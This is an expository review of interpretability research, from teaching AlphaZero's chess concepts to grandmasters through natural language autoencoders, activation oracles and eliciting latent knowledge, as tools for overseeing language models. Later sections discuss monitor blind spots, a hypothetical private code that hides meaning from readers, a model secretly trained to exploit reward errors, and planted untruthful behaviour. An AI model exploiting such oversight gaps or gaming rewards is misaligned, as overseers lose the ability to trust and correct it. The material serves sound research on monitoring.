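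Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn sacrifice "not natural".

Schut and colleagues think the concept involves using tactics that exploit the opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term goals and block the opponent's plans, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. To help interpret the concept, they also mapped how its vector relates to known concepts, and found a positive link to the amount of space White controls. Strong players know each of these ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

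The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. On three they solved as many puzzles after the lesson as before, and on two they solved fewer. The players described some positions as "very complicated", and one called an idea hard to spot even after seeing the solution. But with only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, it is hard to tell whether a player failed to learn a concept or the later puzzles happened to be harder. Some of the successes could also be due to chance. If a player would have solved two of a concept's eight puzzles regardless of the lesson, both would fall in the later four about 21% of the time.

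### How much the grandmasters learned

Pooling the puzzles gives better evidence. The overall score rose by 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 40 if the puzzles are independent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the first grandmaster, who had solved nothing at the start, accounts for five of the 11 extra correct answers. The other three together rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and the interval for their improvement, −5 to 38 points, includes zero.

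Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small given their own counts. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed level on three, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual standard error across concepts is at least 0.32, however the gains were distributed. The 95% interval is then, at its narrowest, 0.16 to 1.54 puzzles. The gain is probably real, but much less certain than the published standard error implies.

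A real gain could also come from something other than learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions that looked wrong at first, a player may start to look for similar moves in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already search for unusual ideas routinely. That is reasonable, but these players missed three quarters of the first puzzles, so they had plenty of room to adjust. The study has no comparison group of players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, although the researchers made that comparison for the student networks. The experiment that trained doctors to tell a person's sex from the retina has a similar gap.

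A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is so much stronger that a matching move will usually be good, but a different move may be equally good. This is a particular concern because the concepts came from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were only 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale for chess strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. If the puzzles resembled those positions, some of the grandmasters' "wrong" answers may have been good moves. An independent chess engine could check this by measuring how much each answer weakened the player's position.

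Finally, the filters limit what we can conclude from the study about AlphaZero as a whole. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had learned from a few examples, so their success on eight of 13 does not mean people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. The first filter may have removed the concepts that are hardest to teach. The search would also have missed any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

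### Scoring an explanation on new positions

The grandmasters learned from examples alone because nobody had a reliable description to give them. Language models can now write descriptions of chess ideas, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduces a way to test whether such a description applies beyond the positions it was based on.

The method starts with a good move and a weaker alternative, and uses the chess engine Stockfish to continue the game from each. Positions that keep the good move's advantage are positives, and positions that follow the weaker move are negatives. An explanation must be a motif, a short program that returns "true" on the positives and "false" on the negatives. The model receives four positives and four negatives before writing its motifs.

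A motif can separate those eight positions for a trivial reason, such as a black pawn on d6. Press and Golubev therefore add "nearby negatives", which begin with the good move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. These boards closely resemble the positives, so the pawn is probably still on d6. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, measured on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives.

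When asked directly, leading language models did badly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, often failing because its motifs were tied to particular pieces on particular squares. It averaged 29.6% with Press and Golubev's method, BinProp. BinProp first has the model build a library of motifs over 100 rounds, keeping those more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and rejecting those that overlap too much with motifs it already has. To explain a move, it picks the motifs from the library that best fit the examples. Average scores rose for all eight models tested. The method also worked for the board game Go, where Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

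These scores are still low. Tossing a coin to answer "true" or "false" for each position would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right. Real motifs do worse because all the positions descend from the same starting board, so a motif that holds in one often holds in nearly all. A motif that is true in all 24 positions scores zero. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the scores, and motifs drawn at random from the same library would be a better baseline than coin tosses.

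Fifteen titled players also compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, with an interval of 49% to 71%, so the preference might be due to chance. Pairs of players who judged the same question agreed 63% of the time, which is a kappa of only about 0.23 given how often they chose each method.

In Fable 5's library, 19 of the 20 motifs also combine several ideas. One of them can be true because of a profitable capture, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king. Such a motif may carry over to new positions because it covers many cases, without showing a player what to look for.

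BinProp does not use the chess engine's internals. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses that idea. But researchers could apply the same test to a concept vector. They would take positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and similar positions where it does not, then ask a language model for motifs and score them on new positions of both kinds. A high-scoring motif would be the description that the grandmasters never had. If all the motifs scored low, researchers could not tell whether the concept has no short description or the language model failed to find it.

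Starting from an engine's activations does not guarantee a better explanation. Press and Golubev also scored an earlier method that probes the engine Leela Chess Zero for 21 known concepts and has a language model write a commentary based on the strongest five. The method averaged 5.1%, barely above direct prompting. In one game, the commentary cited a knight in the centre as the reason for a move. That concept is familiar, but it is not enough to distinguish the good positions from the bad.

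### What professionals learned from Go programs

An experiment with four people cannot show whether players absorb a program's ideas over years. Go provides a natural experiment on this question, because professionals have trained with programs similar to DeepMind's AlphaGo since it defeated a top professional in 2016.

In October 2026, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues published *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, an analysis of professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. For each position, they used the Go program KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, then placed stones at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. The results form a matrix $W$ of links between these groups and areas. Tension is the largest eigenvalue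 of $W$, which is high when many groups and areas are strongly linked.

Tension in professional Go games peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed higher than it was before AlphaGo. Greater skill is unlikely to explain the increase, because among amateurs tension falls as skill rises. Memorised openings can't fully explain it either, because the difference persists into the middle game, where positions are too varied to memorise.

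Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so the timing fits less neatly than the title suggests. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of programs appeared at about that time, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Some of the later rise may therefore continue a trend already under way. No group of professionals went without AI after 2016, so researchers can't use the data to separate AI's effect from that trend.

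It is also hard to say what the players learned. Modern professionals are closer than their predecessors to the strongest programs in overall tension and in the number of stones captured. In other habits, such as how far they play from the previous move, they have not become more like the tournament programs that showed the highest tension. A player could reach higher tension by understanding a new principle, by copying many individual moves, or by facing opponents who do either. Earlier studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite found that exposure to AI was associated with better and more original moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns, which we might expect if players were copying.

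### A stronger teaching test

A follow-up to the grandmaster study could be a controlled experiment with more puzzles. Each player would learn half of the concepts, chosen at random, and take the final test on all of them. Practice and a general willingness to play odd-looking moves should help equally with both halves, so any extra gain on the taught concepts would come from the lessons. Some lessons should be shams that show AlphaZero's moves in a mix of positions from unrelated concepts.

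This would take many more final puzzles than the 51 that the grandmasters attempted. Suppose practice alone raises the score from 25% to 35%, and teaching raises it to 47%. Detecting that difference four times out of five would require about 260 final puzzles on taught concepts and 260 on untaught ones. Few world champions have time for this, but strong players below that level could take part, and whether they can learn the same concepts is also an interesting question.

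The test should also involve more than choosing a move, because a player can find AlphaZero's move for different reasons, without having acquired its concept. After the lessons, players could sort new positions by whether they belong with a concept's prototypes, without choosing a move, and their answers could be checked against the concept vector. The positions outside the concept should be as difficult as those inside it and have equally surprising solutions, or players could sort them by difficulty or surprise alone. Players who sort them well have learned to recognise what the vector detects, even if they cannot describe it.

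## Overseeing language models whose concepts may have no human name

Researchers can ask a language model to define a concept in words and then test whether the definition works. AlphaZero outputs only moves, so the grandmasters had to learn its concepts from examples.

### Teaching a model a new word

A language model converts each word it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma 3, a language model with four billion weights. To teach it a word for flattery, for example, they gave the new word the embedding of an unrelated word, "single", and added a request for that kind of answer, using the new word, to 700 questions. They then adjusted the new word's embedding until the model gave flattering answers. Nothing else in the model changed, so the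 word can only bring out behaviour the model was already capable of.

Next, they asked Gemma what the word meant, put the definition in the prompt in place of the word, and measured how much of the behaviour came back:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{s-s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{examples}}-s_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Here $s$ is the average score of the new answers, $s_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the score of Gemma's usual answers, and $s_{\text{examples}}$ is the score of the training examples. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

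| Behaviour | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked almost as well as the words themselves, but Gemma did not write them alone. It answered a dozen questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a definition. If Gemma's answers displayed the behaviour, Gemini could have described that behaviour instead of Gemma's account of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the overuse of "like". As a control, Gemini could write definitions from ordinary answers that Gemma gave under the word's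 influence. If those definitions worked equally well, asking Gemma for a definition would have added nothing.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the definition produces the same behaviour. The definition for wrong answers scored 127%, but it included an instruction to sometimes reply with a random string of characters. The score measures only wrongness, so it can't distinguish gibberish from a plausible mistake.

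### Definitions that make no sense to people

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of an early version of the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence, although the suggestion had looked like an error. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later summary of the work, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer in plain English does not produce the same terse tone.

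Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the word whose embedding the researchers started from. For the word that causes overuse of "like", Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", all synonyms of the starting word, "single". For the word that causes short answers, it suggested "accurate", the starting word itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap, so part of a synonym's effect may have nothing to do with the new word's training. Testing randomly chosen adjectives would show how much of the gap any unusual request closes. "Lack" is harder to dismiss because its effect was large and carried over to another model.

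A reviewer who rejects every definition that sounds like nonsense will reject some that work. The reviewer can catch this mistake by putting the definition back in the prompt, but still may not understand why the definition works.

All seven behaviours in the table have ordinary names. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a less familiar property: answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Prompts using this word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples. But a second word, trained alongside the first to request short answers, produced more probable answers 72% of the time, so the first word may largely mean "short".

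Some evidence suggests that the word means more. Adding it to a request for answers with many numbers raised the share of more probable answers from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers did not rise. But the share of answers with many numbers fell from 97% to 77%, which may explain part of the increase. Asking Gemma to define the word, and testing the definition, would be more relevant to nameless concepts than anything in the table.

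### Translating activations into sentences

Neologism learning requires examples of the behaviour. If nobody knows what a model is representing, researchers can try to translate its activations directly into sentences.

One approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted a model's activations into a prompt for a modified copy of that model, followed by a question such as whether the original text was positive. The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions to the model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were requests for the words just before or after the activations.

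To measure the oracle's accuracy, the researchers tested it on 20 models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it.

Other tests are less convincing because an oracle may infer the surrounding text and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add no information beyond the input text. The obvious control is to give the text and the same question to a model without access to the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and it often guesses when its confidence is low.

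A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words and needs no questions with known answers. Researchers cannot check a description directly because they do not know what the activation encodes (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

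The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, produces an activation from that description alone. Both copies are first trained on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. In the main training, the verbalizer writes new descriptions and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. A penalty for drifting from its initial writing style helps keep the text readable.

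The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

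Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect, so the description probably captured only part of how the model planned the line.

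Such an edit can also work for a reason other than the one in the description. In another experiment, the description mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model choose odd numbers more often, which the researchers took as evidence of the model's underlying belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the edit may act on the model much like a new instruction in the prompt. The activation affects the choice, but it is unclear whether it encodes a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer.

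### Invented details

NLA descriptions often get the subject right and the details wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered names such as Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell instead.

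Across four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, a language-model judge found that the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Some of these claims may still be true of the activation, since a model can be preparing to write something that is not yet in the text. The descriptions also contained enough information for another judge, which saw only the description, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time.

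The reward depends only on reconstruction, so training doesn't remove the invented claims. A wrong surname may still help the reconstructor if it signals that a surname belongs there. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models, the rate of invented claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. They had expected it to fall because deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

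A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations well even when almost all of its descriptions are implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose initial training examples were entirely implausible. It eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. With normal initial examples, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

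Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about the theme were more often true than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby positions in the text. They read descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by other methods. A description can help researchers decide where to look even if some of its details are wrong. For example, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

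Another remedy is to reward truth as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. This made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge could reward only claims it could check, so it is unclear how much the change improved claims about the model's own processing, which matter most for oversight.

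### Telling a true account from a close rival

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will understand the verbalizer's descriptions correctly. For example, suppose the verbalizer always writes "reward" for "penalty" and "penalty" for "reward", and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but the description misleads a person reading it.

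Denamganaï therefore tested readers directly. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent rivals that changed one or two of its claims. A judge then had to rank the true account first, using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. The score compares the judge's result with its result on shuffled evidence:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{result with shuffled evidence}}{1-\text{result with shuffled evidence}}$$

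With the right descriptions instead of shuffled ones, the judge gained 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation. If the judge scores 0.50 with shuffled descriptions, a 12% gain means it scores 0.56 with the right ones. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. Private codes like the reward–penalty swap did not explain the failure.

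An overseer who can read the conversation would not need the description for this task, so Denamganaï also tested something the overseer could not tell from the conversation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

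*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a related test, in which an agent predicts how a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The agent has either the transcript alone or added help from an oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Bazzani and Mossing report that several such tools, including NLAs, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe shows that missing information is not always the reason such tools fail to help.

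### Reading a game engine's activations directly

If sentences lose information, a language model might do better with the activations themselves. S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, tested this with the chess engine Lc0. A small network converts activations from the engine's second-to-last layer into 32 embeddings, which a language model receives alongside ordinary words. The researchers trained this system, LLAMIA, on six tasks and compared it with a version that received only a written summary of the engine's preferred moves and their estimated values.

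LLAMIA did better than the text version on all six tasks. The difference was largest in ranking puzzles by how interesting people found them, where LLAMIA's rankings correlated with people's at 0.52 and the text version's at 0.08. LLAMIA's commentary on games scored 0.75, compared with 0.40 for the text version. Shuffling the 32 embeddings lowered LLAMIA's performance to about the text version's level, so the improvement came from the engine's activations and not just from the extra input.

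The same approach worked for Go, using activations from KataGo. The language model predicted the moves of human players at two skill levels with 48% and 50% accuracy, about ten percentage points better than it did with text.

S I and colleagues show that one text summary, which listed only the top moves, was a bottleneck. They conclude more broadly that words are a bottleneck. A text giving the engine's probability for every legal move would be a fairer test of whether language itself loses the information.

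Twelve strong players also compared the two systems' commentary and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgments. They saw a bigger difference in strategic insight than in factual accuracy. These results are encouraging for teaching chess, but the players could not tell whether the commentary gave the engine's actual reasons.

A second chess system has the same gap in its evaluation. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to many of Lc0's layers, and the resulting system reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. They judged its explanations by the strength of its moves, its success on puzzles and the coherence of its prose. An explanation could do well on all three and still leave out the feature that led to the move. The system also learned its initial style of explanation from another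 language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would tend to describe an unfamiliar idea in familiar chess terms.

Programs may exchange activations instead of text because that works better, which makes oversight harder in one respect. People can then read what passed between the programs only if someone builds a translator, and the translator would have all the weaknesses of NLAs.

### When a reporter learns what people would believe

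An overseer of a highly capable model needs answers to questions that people cannot check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training a model to answer such questions may go wrong. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show. Thieves steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may represent the theft in its activations even though the video looks normal.

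Suppose developers train a "reporter" to predict from those activations whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and in those cases two strategies give the same answers. The reporter can translate what the system represents, or it can predict what a person watching the video would believe. After the theft, the first strategy gives "no" and the second gives "yes".

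The training data may even favour a reporter that predicts people's beliefs over one that translates what the model knows. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator agrees with 99% of the labels, while a reporter that predicts people's beliefs, including their mistakes, agrees with all of them. More data of the same kind would not remove this advantage.

One reply is to penalise complicated or slow reporters, since predicting a person's beliefs sounds harder than reading off an existing fact. Christiano and colleagues answer that translating the system's concepts into ours could be the harder task if the two are very different. They reject any proposal for which they can imagine a plausible failure, so a proposal they reject might still work on the systems people actually build.

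Experiments give some reason for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without Bob and applied them to prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training. The probes' outputs usually matched the correct answer rather than what the model would say. But the experiments used familiar questions with known answers, and the models had learned their errors in a simple, artificial way.

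Activation oracles resemble Christiano and colleagues' reporter because they also learn from questions with known answers. NLAs may still have the problem, even though their reward does not depend on any person's beliefs. Their descriptions start from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and the experiment with implausible guesses showed that the reward does little to correct a bad start. Starting from reasonable human guesses could therefore produce descriptions that people find believable.

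Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge writers' ages, the historical period of books and the native language of essay writers. With almost every wording of the questions, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable reader did not need the activations. For the strongest model, there may be no more capable reader, and people would then also have no recorded answer to check the description against. The model that writes the description may also be untrustworthy.

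### Do concepts become stranger beyond human level?

How serious this problem becomes depends partly on whether models' concepts become more or less familiar to people as the models become more capable. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat better ones to be harder, because their concepts are confused. Models near human level would be easier again because they form clear concepts like ours. Beyond that level, models' concepts would become increasingly alien. Hubinger presents this as a sketched curve, not a measurement.

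The opposing view is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so capable systems will converge on them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with image models by checking whether captions that a language model places close together belong to pictures that an image model also places close together. The match was closer for better language models, but even the best score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the models may still differ considerably. The models also learned from text and pictures that people made, so any human concepts they share may come from that data.

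AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games. Its mix of familiar chess concepts and unexplained patterns gives each view some support. Both views could be true of the same system if it rediscovers most of what people know and then adds concepts of its own.

Comparisons across model sizes give mixed results. A larger version of the protein model ESM-2 had features for many more known biological concepts than the smallest version. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found no such improvement in image models. Participants predicted which images would activate a unit, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier. The study tested individual units, so the newer models might have clear concepts that are spread across many units.

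The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than those for two smaller Claude models. More of the largest model's activations might be hard to describe in words, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave each NLA a different amount of training. The Opus NLA also did best on four of their five tests of useful information, so its lower scores are weak evidence that the model has concepts with no human name.

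A direct test of Olah's conjecture would compare models of increasing ability on one task, including some better than any person. Researchers would train SAEs of the same size on each model, have people label the features, and test the labels on new samples. They would also need to weight features by their effect on the output, because a few unfamiliar features could matter more than thousands of familiar ones. Chess would suit this test because engines cover the whole range of ability and the quality of each move is easy to measure.

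### Judging a model by the features it uses

Some researchers propose approving or rejecting a model based on how it reaches its answers, which could help when people cannot check the answers themselves. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small scale in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They looked at the SAE features that most influenced the classifier and removed those that seemed to concern gender. After some retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although they used no balanced data to correct it.

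This worked because a person could tell that a feature for "she" should not affect the answer. Nobody could make that judgment about a feature without a name. Even a named feature may be mislabeled. An overseer who removes a feature called "gender" may also leave the same information in other features, as with vowels in HuBERT.

An SAE may also have no feature for the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the program that rewards its answers. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents with an NLA sometimes found the connection without access to the model's training data. The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model, so its weights already reflected the secret training. Still,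 an overseer who approved the model because every SAE feature looked harmless would have made a mistake.

A second proposal does not require anyone to understand the features. Researchers record which features or patterns of activation normally accompany a model's good behaviour, then flag any output accompanied by unusual ones. In the vault example, the video would usually look normal because the diamond was in front of the camera. After the theft it would look normal for some other reason, and the activations might show the difference. Mallen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on their models with planted errors, and it distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

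Even that accuracy could produce too many false alarms. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary outputs would catch about 85% of the bad ones. Among 100,000 outputs of which 100 are bad, it would flag about 85 bad outputs and 10,000 ordinary ones. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary outputs would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 but miss half of the bad outputs.

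Unfamiliar features also do not necessarily indicate danger, since a model that receives a question on a new subject will use features that were inactive in the trusted examples. Conversely, a model could deceive someone while using only familiar features, such as those for persuasion and for what the listener believes. If the trusted examples already include deception that nobody noticed, the detector will treat that deception as normal.

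Flags are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to block. An overseer could remove an unfamiliar feature and see whether the model's decision changes, then do the same with equally active familiar features as a control. If the unfamiliar feature clearly matters, the overseer could strengthen it on many harmless prompts, collect the answers, and train a new word that reproduces the change. The model could then propose a definition of the word, and the overseer could test whether the definition has the same effect on prompts not used in training. If no definition works, the overseer would know that an important part of the decision has no explanation yet, which is a good reason to limit what the model may do without supervision.
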